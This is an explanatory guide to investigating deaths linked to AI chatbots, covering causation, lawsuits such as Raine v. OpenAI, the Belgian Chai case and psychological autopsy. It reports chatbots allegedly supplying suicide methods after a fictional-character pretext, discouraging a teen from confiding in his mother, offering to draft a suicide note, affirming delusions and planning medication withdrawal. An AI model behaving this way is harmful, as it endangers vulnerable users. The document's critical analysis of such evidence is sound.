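# How to Investigate Deaths in Which an AI Chatbot May Have Played a Part

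## What it means for a chatbot to have contributed to a death

An AI-implicated death is a death that someone has publicly linked to a person's use of a chatbot, whether or not the link is causal. The user may be the person who died or, in a killing, the killer. A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in fluent language; the best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. The first such death to get wide attention became public in March 2023, when a Belgian widow told reporters that her husband had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot on an app called Chai. As of December 2026, the public record includes dozens of these deaths. Most of the information about them comes from the press and from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits and state what a plaintiff alleges but has not yet proved.

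Most of the deaths are suicides. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a suit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Some are killings of other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025 after conversations in which, according to press reports, ChatGPT affirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. Others follow an overdose or a change of medication. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that she died after ChatGPT helped her stop taking her seizure drug, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). A few are accidents. Thongbue Wongbandue, aged 76, died in March 2025 of injuries from a fall while hurrying for a train to meet a woman who was in fact a Meta chatbot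 persona.

Very few of these deaths have led to an official finding about the chatbot's role. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) collected 71 news articles on 36 cases. Of the 61 entries whose evidence they could classify, one rested on police or medical documents. Even an official proceeding may not reach a finding on cause. The Guardian (2026) reported that at the inquest (a coroner's public fact-finding hearing) into the death of Luca Cella Walker, the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said ChatGPT seemed to apply "an element of worry" to the questions put to it, "but it certainly doesn't stop the conversation". His remark raises a concern about how the product behaves, but leaves open whether Walker would have lived if the conversation had stopped.

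### Ways of contributing

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports 13 new complaints against the company in two days, including those eight. The states allege that ChatGPT has promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice, and encouraged paranoia and delusions. An investigator would need different evidence for each of these.

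A chatbot can contribute to a death by supplying information that a person then uses. Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced a 25-day plan for coming off the drug. To test such a claim, an investigator would want to know whether she followed the plan (from pharmacy records, leftover pills and blood tests) and whether she would have stopped anyway or found similar advice elsewhere. Information can contribute to a death even if the person obtained it under a pretext. Walker had said that he was asking for research purposes, and whether a company should have seen through that is a question about fault rather than contribution.

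Encouragement is a separate question from information, because a person may already know everything they need to know. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that, of 3,466 US adolescents surveyed, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These are the respondents' own descriptions, and "encouraged" could cover anything from explicit urging to clumsy sympathy. Proof in a single death requires the exact words, what came before them, and some sign of how the person took them. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, wrote to a Character.AI chatbot that he could come home right now, and it replied "please do, my sweet king". He died minutes later. The timing suggests that the reply moved him to act, but he may already have decided. In Psychiatric Times' *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025), the psychiatrist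 Hyler treats the dialogue as context and the unlocked gun in the house as the decisive factor. The company and the family agreed to settle their lawsuit in January 2026, which left the question undecided.

A chatbot's replies might also discourage contact with other people. The Wan complaint alleges that ChatGPT told her to hide the plan from her doctors. Usually the claim is vaguer and concerns a slow withdrawal, which makes it hard to tell whether chatbot use led to the isolation or the isolation led to chatbot use. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts of harm that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of them, but companionship was also the most common reason for using a chatbot, so some of these people were probably lonely before they began. The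 rate of reported isolation also differed by 53.9 percentage points between users' own reports and those of people close to them. An investigator would do better with dated traces of contact, such as calls, messages and missed appointments, from before and during the chatbot use.

When a chatbot reinforces a delusion (a fixed false belief that resists evidence), the question is how much of the delusion came from the user and how much from the chatbot. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine with two tendencies of language models: sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, and hallucination, or producing fluent falsehoods. This mechanism is plausible but still provisional. Morrin and colleagues' clinicians found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts and validation by the chatbot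 in 50 of those 102, though two raters reading the same account agreed only moderately on whether a delusion was present (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The accounts were retrospective and unverified, and Morrin and colleagues say they cannot support conclusions about cause. In an individual death, investigators would need evidence of when the belief began, which parts of it first appeared in the chatbot's replies, and whether the person acted on those parts.

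The last possibility is that the chatbot failed to respond to a warning. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT, and not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Because an omission leaves no harmful message to cite, anyone who calls it a cause must specify the missing response (a crisis line number, a refusal to continue, an alert to a person) and show that it would have worked. Neither step is easy. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, note that AI companies have not agreed on when a system should pass a user to human services, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear confinement in a psychiatric ward.

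### General causation, specific causation and the counterfactual

In public argument, people tend to confuse two questions about cause. General causation concerns whether chatbot conversations of a given kind can raise the risk of death. Specific causation concerns whether a chatbot conversation contributed to a particular death.

How much work the general and specific questions each take depends on the kind of death. Doctors knew long before chatbots that stopping a seizure drug can bring on seizures and that seizures can kill, so the dispute in the Wan case is likely to be about the specific question of whether she stopped because of the plan and whether stopping killed her. In deaths involving encouragement to suicide, the general question is also still open.

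An answer to the general question would not settle the specific one. Take invented figures: of 1,000 people at high risk, 40 would die by suicide within two years without chatbots, and 50 die when all of them have conversations of a certain kind. The conversations have then raised the risk. But nothing in the figures identifies which of the 50 deaths are the extra ones, and the best that anyone could say of a given death is that the chance of its being one of them is

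(50 − 40) / 50 = 1/5.

Even this is true only if the conversations prevented no deaths. If they had prevented 15 deaths and caused 25, the total would still be 50, but the conversations would have caused half of them. The figures also don't show whether anyone who would have died within the two years anyway died sooner because of a conversation.

Both questions depend on what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently or had not been used. These are separate comparisons, and investigators have to say which one they mean. If they mean a different answer, they also have to specify it, since a refusal, a crisis number and a call to a relative might have led to different outcomes.

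The comparison can lead to several verdicts besides "no effect". The chatbot may have been the sole cause, enough by itself to produce the death. It may have been a contributing cause, meaning that several factors together produced the death and it would not have happened without the chatbot. Or the chatbot may have changed only the timing, by hastening or delaying a death that would have happened anyway.

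Tom is a hypothetical 40-year-old man who has lived with depression for years and loses his job in March. He talks to a chatbot most nights. In May he writes that he intends to kill himself. The chatbot gives him the number of a crisis line, he calls it, and he survives the night. In September he writes that his sister would be better off without him, and adds that he might ring her. The chatbot agrees that she would be better off and advises him to leave her in peace. He dies the next day.

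The chatbot was a contributing cause if we compare what happened with a September in which its reply urged him to call his sister, provided that she would have picked up and that talking to her would have helped. If we compare it with a year without the chatbot, the answer may reverse, because he might have died in May. Other evidence could also change the answer, even though the transcript, the stored text of his conversations, would stay the same. If a notebook shows that in August he had already chosen the day and decided against ringing anyone, the September reply may have changed nothing. If it names a day in October, the reply may have brought his death forward by a few weeks.

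An investigator who concludes that the chatbot changed only the timing of Tom's death is claiming that nothing in the extra weeks he would have had could have changed his mind. That claim needs its own evidence, because suicidal crises pass. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation. With those extra weeks, Tom might not have died in October either.

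The counterfactual test also has a well-known gap. If two things were each enough to cause a death, removing either one would not have prevented it, so neither counts as a cause under the test. This could happen if someone found the same dangerous instructions through a chatbot and on a web forum. The investigator must instead trace which source the person relied on.

### Why suicide is hard to attribute

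Suicide rarely has a single cause, so an investigator should almost never expect to find that a chatbot was the sole cause. The risk factors that Saltz and Leibowicz list include recent legal trouble and other stressful events, isolation, a history of trauma, access to lethal means, and conditions such as depression, bipolar disorder and substance use. Past self-harm and past attempts are the strongest predictors. Many of these factors also make people more likely to turn to a chatbot at night, so heavy use would be associated with suicide even if the conversations had no effect.

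Clinicians also predict individual deaths poorly. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, said that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A clinician who predicted death for all hundred would be wrong about at least 96 of them.

Investigators work backwards from a death, and people can explain many events they could not have predicted, such as car crashes. A transcript and a toxicology report can establish much of what happened. But the finding also depends on whether this person would have lived had the chatbot replied differently. That is a prediction about one individual, and it is as weak as other predictions of that kind. Knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge, because messages that looked ambiguous when the person sent them can afterwards look like clear warnings.

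There may be no single message that led to the death. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) describes a minority of users who drift into delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with risk rarely appearing at a single moment. If that is the usual pattern, an inquiry that reads only the last night's conversation could miss the chatbot's contribution or mistake an ordinary reply for the decisive one.

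The same long record may hold replies that lowered the risk. A chatbot is available at any hour and seems to offer privacy without judgement, and some people find it easier to disclose suicidal thoughts to a machine than to a clinician. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which mental health chatbots brought short-term reductions in depression and anxiety, though in structured trials that did not monitor harms systematically. OpenAI, which denies that ChatGPT caused the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, counts more than 100 replies directing him to seek help. An investigator should weigh such replies, like any others, by what followed them, such as whether the person called for help, told someone, or slept. Talking to the chatbot may instead have raised the risk if it relieved someone just enough that they never told a person who could have acted. People whom a chatbot helped through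 a bad night do not appear in any list of deaths, so a collection of cases will always make chatbots look more dangerous than they are on balance, and nobody can tell from the cases by how much.

### What an investigation has to establish

Four questions follow, and they apply to every kind of AI-implicated death.

1. What was said? This means the whole exchange over months, on both sides, with times. A screenshot that a relative chose, or a passage that a lawyer quoted, may be accurate and still mislead.
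2. What did the person believe? They may have taken the chatbot for a tool, a friend, a conscious being or an authority on medicine, and the same sentence carries different weight in each case. Their intentions belong here too, including whether they had settled on a course before the conversation turned to it.
3. What else was happening? Illness, medication, drink, debt, bereavement, a quarrel, other websites and access to lethal means all compete with the chatbot as explanations or combine with it. The press record is thin on this point: 38 of Chung and colleagues' 71 articles left the person's history of mental illness unreported or unknown.
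4. What would have happened otherwise? No document contains the answer. An investigator has to build it from how the person behaved in earlier crises, from who was near enough to help that night, and from what the same version of the chatbot replies when someone puts the same conversation to it again.

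## News reports and court complaints as evidence

Outsiders rarely see a whole transcript. They see passages that a relative found, a lawyer or reporter selected, and other journalists then copied or summarised. Each of these people has reasons to choose some deaths and messages over others, and a reader who knows those reasons can better judge how much weight to give a quotation.

### How a death enters the public record

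Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025) reports that his father searched his phone, expecting to find any clues in text messages or social media. He found them in ChatGPT instead, and read for hours. He told his wife that Adam had been "best friends with ChatGPT". She read the conversations too and said, "ChatGPT killed my son." Both descriptions could be true, but only hers is a claim about cause, and the parents took that claim to court. A friend introduced them to Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, which had already helped to sue Character.AI. She and the law firm Edelson filed the case in August 2025.

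Most deaths in which a chatbot may have played a part probably never reach the news or the courts. A relative has to unlock the device, think of opening a chatbot app, find that the chats still exist, and be willing to tell strangers about them. The Raines' lawyers write that without that search the chatbot's role "would have remained hidden forever". Sophie Rottenberg's death is known because her mother, Laura Reiley, spoke about it to reporters such as Chatterjee. If someone lived alone, deleted the chats or had a family that preferred silence, the public may find nothing. Lawyers also need something to plead, so the deaths that surface are likely to be those with striking messages. There is no obvious way for conversations in which a chatbot behaved well before a death to reach the news.

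Lawyers also filter the evidence by choosing which messages to quote. Adam and ChatGPT exchanged thousands of messages, about geometry, Spanish grammar, driving law, politics and girls as well as suicide, and his parents' lawyers included a small selection in the complaint. His parents declined to give the Times the full transcript, so the newspaper took its chat quotations from the complaint. Its interviews with family and friends are independent evidence about Adam's life, but the chat quotations add nothing to the lawyers' selection.

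The lawyers introduce Adam as a bright, ambitious boy who liked martial arts and thought of becoming a doctor. They also quote him on the recent deaths of his dog and his grandmother. The Times added that he had lost his place on the basketball team, that a chronic illness had moved him to online schooling, and that he often slept late into the day. Medical records, therapists' notes and family quarrels stay private unless the family discloses them or a court orders their disclosure. Readers therefore get more detail about the chatbot's part than about much of the rest of the person's life.

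Lawyers also supply the story in a form newsrooms can use. On the day of filing, Tech Justice Law (2025) issued a press release with family photographs and a contact for reporters. The group said ChatGPT had allegedly "validated, encouraged and assisted" Adam in planning his suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same way that October. OpenAI, too, published its own account of the Raine case on the day it answered the complaint.

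Small errors can enter a story as outlets repeat it. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*, working from the Times, reported an allegation that the chatbot "helped him write the first draft" of a suicide note. In the amended complaint, the lawyers write only that it offered to, though the original complaint may have been worded differently. The blog post *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025) repeated an Ars Technica headline that mentioned "suicide notes in chat logs", while the Times reported that there was no note. These reports may all be accurate, since the chat could contain a draft even if there was no note in the room, but a reader would need the transcript to know.

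### What each kind of court document is worth

A complaint is an argument written by one side's lawyers. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in the Raine suit, the parents speak from personal knowledge about themselves and "upon information and belief" about everything else, which means they believe the allegations and expect to prove them. A California lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to have it after discovery, when each side can compel the other to produce records. Inventing a message would also be reckless because the defendant holds the original chat logs. A complaint is therefore fairly good evidence that the quoted messages exist, but weaker evidence of their context and almost no evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

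The defendant replies in an answer, and some answers are more informative than others. In a separate federal suit by Elon Musk's company xAI, OpenAI (2025) responded to each paragraph of the complaint in turn, so a reader can see which facts it admitted. In the Raine case it filed a general denial, which California permits when the plaintiffs have not sworn to their complaint. A general denial rejects every allegation at once, so a reader cannot tell which of the quoted messages OpenAI would dispute, if any. Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists the accompanying defences, which include lack of causation, comparative fault (the idea that Adam shared the responsibility), misuse, and Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. These defences are also allegations, which OpenAI would have to support.

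A sworn declaration is a written statement that a witness signs under penalty of perjury. Adam's father could swear to how he found and copied the chats, and an OpenAI engineer could swear to how the company's systems stored them. A named person would then be answerable for the details, but only for those he or she knew firsthand. Neither could swear to what Adam would have done if the chatbot's replies had been different.

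An exhibit is the document itself. The lawyers reproduce one in the complaint, a page of OpenAI's early guidelines that required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. The most useful exhibit in a case like this would be a complete, timestamped transcript that both parties accepted as genuine. It would establish what Adam and ChatGPT wrote, but the lawyers would still have to prove the conversation's effect on Adam.

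### Raine v. OpenAI, claim by claim

The parents' first main claim is that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods starting in January 2025 and that he died by one it had described. Their lawyers support this with dated exchanges. OpenAI replies that he evaded the safeguards, and that he told ChatGPT he had also found such information on another AI platform and a website. The quotations partly support OpenAI's account. After ChatGPT resisted one question, Adam wrote that he was "building a character", and it then answered. But they also show that ChatGPT had suggested a fictional purpose before he claimed one. A reader can treat it as close to established that ChatGPT supplied the information. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, but that objection does not dispute that the quotations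 are accurate. It is much less clear whether he relied on ChatGPT or on the other sources. An investigator would have to compare the times of the chats with those of his other searches.

The lawyers support their claim about isolation with a handful of messages. After a difficult talk between Adam and his mother, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and went on: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The complaint has an ellipsis between the request and that sentence, while the Times prints them as if they were consecutive. The missing words may be trivial, or ChatGPT may have used them to urge him to tell someone in person, which would change how the exchange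 reads.

OpenAI's main reply on this point is that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", as quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by Carrier Management (2025). The parents' side does not really deny that such messages existed. Their lawyers mention "perfunctory crisis resources" and "gentle suggestions to reach out for help", and his father saw helpline messages repeatedly. The Washington Post, using an analysis supplied by the family's lawyers, reported 74 suicide warnings. The two totals may differ because they count different things, such as warnings with a helpline number and suggestions to talk to a parent, but nobody can reconcile them without the counting rules. Even an agreed total would not settle much, because a transcript with a hundred referrals can also contain a few messages that discouraged disclosure, and those may have come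 when he was readiest to tell someone.

MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company's filing also says Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored him. The complaint similarly quotes him as saying that he had tried, without words, to get his mother to notice an injury. But these messages are his own account of how other people behaved. Those people may never have understood that he was asking for help, and an investigator would have to ask them.

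The parents also allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam, treated his plans as meaningful and offered to help with a suicide note. The lawyers quote the offer at length but give two dates for it. Their introduction puts it five days before his death, while their detailed account puts it in the early hours of 10 April, the day before. The discrepancy matters because an offer made the day before the death looks more like a trigger than one made five days before. OpenAI has answered with its general denial and its "full reading" of the history. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life. The offer is well supported, but nothing in the lawyers' quotations shows that Adam accepted it.

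Other claims concern what OpenAI knew. The lawyers write that the company's systems tracked Adam's crisis "in real-time" and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The photograph he sent on the last night scored 0%. The lawyers do not explain where the scores came from. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* carried some of the complaint's word counts on the day of filing, before discovery could have produced any company records. OpenAI offers its safety classifier (a program that scores messages for danger) to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run Adam's chats through it afterwards. In that case the scores would be evidence of what the program can detect, but an investigator would need the company's logs to learn what OpenAI recorded or what any employee saw at the time.

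The lawyers' comparison of word counts also needs care. They stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, but chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users, and a notice giving a suicide helpline number would add to ChatGPT's total.

The parents also claim that OpenAI weakened its rules. According to their lawyers, ChatGPT had to refuse discussions of self-harm until May 2024. After that it had to stay in the conversation and give users a space "to feel heard and understood", and in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide off its list of prohibited content. The change is well supported, because the allegations cite OpenAI's own guidelines, which a reader can check, and a member of OpenAI's safety team told the Times that an earlier version gave a crisis hotline and would not otherwise engage. The motive is in dispute. The parents say the company made the change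 to keep people using the product, while the employee said that experts thought continued dialogue might offer better support and that users found the cut-off jarring.

The lawyers add that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January, before the February change, to more than 300 a day in April. This timing alone doesn't show that the change caused the increase. He had also taken out a paid account in January, was studying at home, and was in a worsening crisis, any of which could have increased his use.

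OpenAI has conceded more about its safeguards than about anything else. It told the Times that they can become less reliable in long conversations. Its head of applications, Fidji Simo, wrote to employees that some of the replies Adam received showed where "our safeguards did not work as intended". Companies seldom volunteer such statements, so Simo's is one of the most reliable pieces of evidence in the case. But it concerns the quality of the replies, and Simo did not say that better ones would have saved Adam.

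The last claim is that ChatGPT caused the death. Adam's parents believe he would still be alive without it, and their lawyers call his death the "inevitable result" of OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI answers that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that the company also pointed to a history of depression and to a medication. The complaint also contains evidence of this history, quoting Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Such a history is evidence against ChatGPT being the sole cause but leaves open whether it contributed, since someone can live with suicidal thoughts for years and die when something else changes.

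In the last exchange that the lawyers quote, ChatGPT wrote that Adam had named 1 August as his date, but he died in April. The published passages do not show whether something brought the date forward or he had never settled on it.

OpenAI's misuse defence is oddly similar to the parents' case. PC Gamer quotes its lawyers as arguing that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT "caused or contributed to" the harm, "in whole or in part". This is stock legal language, meant to cover every possibility, but it allows for a death to have several contributors. If that is right, showing that Adam broke the terms of use would not by itself rule out a contribution from the chatbot's replies.

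The phrase "full reading" also overstates what a transcript can show. Even if a complete transcript showed that the lawyers' excerpts were unrepresentative, it would not show that the replies had no effect on him, because that depends on how he would have acted without them.

### The dispute over the sealed transcripts

OpenAI gave the court the chat transcripts under seal, so the judge and the parties could read them but the public could not. It said it wanted to limit how much sensitive material it made public. On 17 December 2025 it added that the Raine family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on the rest. By then the company had publicly based its argument on its reading of the full chat history, which reporters could not check.

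Sealing did not keep everything private, because the family had its own copy of the transcripts. PolitiFact quoted portions the family had provided, and the Post had the lawyers' analysis. Reporters had more evidence as a result, but one side had again chosen what they saw. The court's decision therefore directly affects attribution, because full release would let outsiders check the ellipses, the disputed date and both sides' totals. It would also expose the boy's medical history and whatever he had written about friends and relatives who never agreed to publication.

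In another case against OpenAI, brought by Mark Walters, a technology law clinic at New York University persuaded a Georgia court to unseal part of the file. The clinic was not a party to the suit, and neither side objected. In Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), the judge found that no one had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. That ruling does not bind a California court, and a teenager's conversations about suicide raise a much stronger privacy interest. A middle course would be to release the transcript with names and third parties' details removed and every removal marked, so that readers could see where something was missing.

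### The Belgian case of 2023

The Raine record is incomplete but unusually detailed. The record of the Belgian death of March 2023 is much less so. According to the newspaper La Libre Belgique, the Chai user was a father of two in his thirties who had grown increasingly anxious about climate change. For six weeks he had been talking to Eliza, the app's default character. His widow said that without those conversations he would still be alive. The newspaper withheld the couple's real names and printed excerpts from the chats.

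The widow is a good witness to her husband's mood and to how he spent those weeks. Her statement about what would have happened without the chatbot is a sincere belief that she formed after his death. The excerpts show some of how the chatbot wrote to him, but not the messages in between or how he first raised the subject. Because he is anonymous, other reporters could not easily look for an official record or speak to people who knew him. Much of the later coverage repeats the same account.

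Chai responded by adding a notice that appears beneath the chat when users discuss potentially unsafe topics. A Vice journalist who then tested the app found that it still supplied very harmful material about suicide when asked. The test is good evidence of how the app behaved after the death, but it does not show what Eliza told this man, whose conversations had a different history and came before the change. On the public evidence, it is reasonable to believe that he had long and troubling exchanges with the chatbot and that his widow blames them, but a reader cannot responsibly give even a rough probability that they contributed to his death.

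### Grading the record

It helps to trace each repeated fact in these sources to its origin. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that the family's attorneys shared Adam's account data with the Post, while the Post wrote that they shared an analysis of it. Storyboard18 credits the Post's figures to the lawsuit. All three reports rely on one source, the family's lawyers. OpenAI's "more than 100 times" also appears in many articles but comes from a single filing. Gizmodo noted that it was quoting that filing from NBC and Bloomberg, which had not linked to it, and that the document was not yet on the court's website. The same caution applies to the eight state lawsuits of October 2026, which Bernard and Hendrix found to share counsel and large identical passages.

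Investigators should next separate quoted words from paraphrase and check whose words they are. In the Bloomberg report, Adam tells the chatbot that he "exhibited multiple significant risk factors for self-harm". The phrasing doesn't sound like a teenager's because it comes from OpenAI's lawyers, who were characterising what he had typed. His own words might suggest something milder or worse. Summaries can also get basic facts wrong. For example, MLex puts Adam's death in 2024, a year early.

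Omissions from a quoted chat deserve as much attention as the quoted words. Ellipses, rows of asterisks, bracketed notes and jumps in date can all mark them. At one point the lawyers replace a protective reply with the note "Initially resists, providing crisis resources", then quote the harmful reply that followed. Other cuts are unmarked. In their introduction, the lawyers end one of ChatGPT's last replies about Adam's preparations with a full stop, but a longer quotation later in the document shows that the sentence continued, "but only under the right conditions". The reply is alarming in both versions, but someone who read only the introduction would not know it was qualified.

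Investigators can then grade each fact separately. Grading whole documents works badly because a single page of a complaint may contain an exact quotation, an unexplained statistic and a guess about motive.

| Grade | What stands behind the fact | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A complete transcript that both sides accept | Not public in either case | What each side wrote, and in what order |
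| 2 | Exact, dated words in a court filing, or an admission that hurts the speaker | The "honestly wise" reply; Simo's message to employees | That the words exist |
| 3 | What a witness personally saw | The family's memory that Adam was withdrawn in his last month | The person's life and behaviour, allowing for hindsight |
| 4 | A party's total, summary or undated excerpt | 377 flagged messages; more than 100 directions to seek help; the excerpts from Eliza | That there is something to check |
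| 5 | A retelling of any of these | 404 Media's version of the suicide note | Nothing beyond its origin |

The table omits the parents' statement that ChatGPT killed their son and OpenAI's denial because both are conclusions, which can be no better than the graded facts and reasoning that support them. A settlement does not belong in the table either, since a company may pay to avoid publicity whether or not it expects to lose.

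### Whether anyone knows enough about suicide to blame a chatbot

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that these lawsuits assume a knowledge of suicide that nobody has, an objection that would remain even if the sources were perfect. The article draws on a New York Times profile of clinicians who want a new way to assess risk. One of them, the psychiatrist Igor Galynker, lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years, and none had told him that they intended to harm themselves. In one literature review, about half of those who died had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. Marisa Russello, who survived an attempt, had not been suicidal earlier that evening, and the impulse overtook her on the way home from a cinema. The article argues that if specialists cannot foresee the death of a patient they are treating, lawyers and commentators cannot know that a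 person would have lived had a chatbot replied differently.

Much of this is right. It counts strongly against the word "inevitable" in the Raine complaint, and against any claim that a chatbot alone turned a contented person into a suicidal one. But it counts equally against OpenAI, because if nobody understands suicide well enough to say that ChatGPT caused this death, nobody can rule that out by reading the chats.

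The article also sets too high a standard of proof for the plaintiffs. It says that blaming the chatbot means asserting that the person's "frantic hopelessness" would have evaporated without it. To show that the chatbot contributed, plaintiffs need only show that the person would not otherwise have died when they did. Someone may stay hopeless and still live through the night because a relative walks in. Russello's own attempt ended because something interrupted it, and the interruption mattered even if nobody can explain why the impulse came over her. By the same reasoning, a message that makes an interruption less likely could contribute to a death whose deeper causes remain unknown. The closest example in the published record is the exchange in which Adam wanted someone to find a sign of his plan.

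Techdirt's evidence also fits some deaths better than others. Galynker's patients had concealed their intentions, and Russello had formed none until that night. Adam described his intentions in writing, for months, to the chatbot whose role is in question. An investigator would have far more evidence than those clinicians had, though that does not make his death predictable.

The article concedes that chatbots can make things worse for someone already in crisis, which is close to conceding that they can contribute to a death. In the comments, one reader asked whether we would excuse a friend who heard about someone's plan to die and called it a good idea. Another suggested asking whether the company had taken reasonable precautions, instead of trying to establish cause. That question is easier to answer from documents, but it is about fault, and a company's carelessness may have made no difference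 to a particular death.

The reply to Techdirt is right in principle, because an investigator can find that a chatbot contributed to a suicide without fully understanding what causes suicide. But that finding requires evidence in each case. In Adam Raine's case, the evidence would have to show that someone would have found what he wanted to leave in view, understood it, and been able to keep him safe. Neither the press reports nor the pleadings provide this evidence, and much of it would have to come from the people around him.

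## Psychological autopsy

The people who knew Adam Raine are the ones to ask whether anyone would have found the sign he wanted to leave and kept him safe. Suicide researchers have an established method for asking such questions, the psychological autopsy, which uses interviews and records to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind in a structured way. It is probably the best method for learning what else was happening in someone's life. It is much weaker at showing what caused a death, and its inventors developed it for a different purpose.

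### Origins in Los Angeles

The first study of this kind was probably Gregory Zilboorg's investigation of 93 consecutive suicides among New York police officers between 1934 and 1940, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Autopsy, Psychological*. The name came from Los Angeles in the late 1950s, when the county coroner, Theodore Curphey, faced a growing number of drug deaths that could have been accidents or suicides. A physical autopsy often could not show which. *Evolution of the Psychological Autopsy* (Botello, Noguchi and colleagues, 2013) traces the method to the coroner's collaboration with the city's Suicide Prevention Center. Two psychologists there, Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow, and the psychiatrist Robert Litman reconstructed each person's last months and advised the coroner on whether the person had meant to die. The method became widely known in 1962, when the team investigated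 the death of Marilyn Monroe, which the coroner ruled a probable suicide.

In most AI-implicated suicides, nobody disputes that the person meant to die, but people disagree about why. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* recounts how researchers soon began using psychological autopsies to study why people die by suicide. This is harder than establishing intent because the answer depends on what would have happened without the suspected cause, as well as on the person's state of mind.

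The original use of psychological autopsy may still matter when someone dies of an overdose after asking a chatbot about drugs. Coroners can find it very hard to judge whether such deaths were intentional. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Suicide Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that between 5% and 8% of opioid deaths in the United States are classified as undetermined, but that in Maryland the share was 80% when the psychiatrist Paul Nestadt began working with the state's medical examiner in 2020. He now has a grant to examine which of Maryland's opioid deaths were intentional.

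Few teams do this work, because it is slow and expensive. Puerto Rico is the only US state or territory that requires psychological autopsies of suicides, under a 2024 law.

### How a team reconstructs a life

A team usually finds families through a coroner or medical examiner. For Nestadt's first major project, on people aged 15 to 21, the Maryland office obtained consent from 13 families, and his group conducted 17 long interviews. Families who agree may differ from those who refuse. For example, a family that wants to warn others about a chatbot may be especially willing to talk.

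The choice of informants depends on what the team needs to know. A parent or partner usually knows most about someone's childhood and medical history, while a sibling or close friend may know more about a young person's recent life. For chatbot use, the best informant may be whoever saw the person's screen. The team also needs a rule for handling conflicting accounts, since a mother and a friend may both be right if the person behaved differently around each of them.

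Teams differ widely in how long after a death they hold interviews. In *Risk factors for suicide in Hungary*, the median gap was five days. A team in Seville waited between three and 18 months, according to *Predictive validity of the SAD PERSONS and NO HOPE scales*. *Psychiatric and Psychosocial Factors of Suicide Decedents and Survivor of Suicide Loss* reports that South Korea's national programme accepts gaps of up to three years. An early interview draws on fresher memories but intrudes on people in shock. Relatives interviewed late have had months to settle on an explanation, and they may have read the chats.

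The interview mixes fixed and open questions. In *The Role of Adolescence in Development Paths Toward Suicide*, investigators met each informant two or three times, for two to three hours on average. They went through medical history and adverse life events, and had the informant answer a standard set of diagnostic questions on the dead person's behalf. Open questions can bring out things that no checklist includes. One friend told Nestadt's team how annoying it had been that the young man kept jumping in front of the friend's gun in a video game. Nestadt thinks this may have been a kind of rehearsal for death. It may also have been ordinary mischief that the friend would have forgotten if the young man had lived.

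Investigators then check these accounts against records. They use hospital and coroner's files, diaries, text messages and any suicide note. For a teenager, they would also want school attendance and marks. Records made before the death are especially useful because nobody wrote them to explain it.

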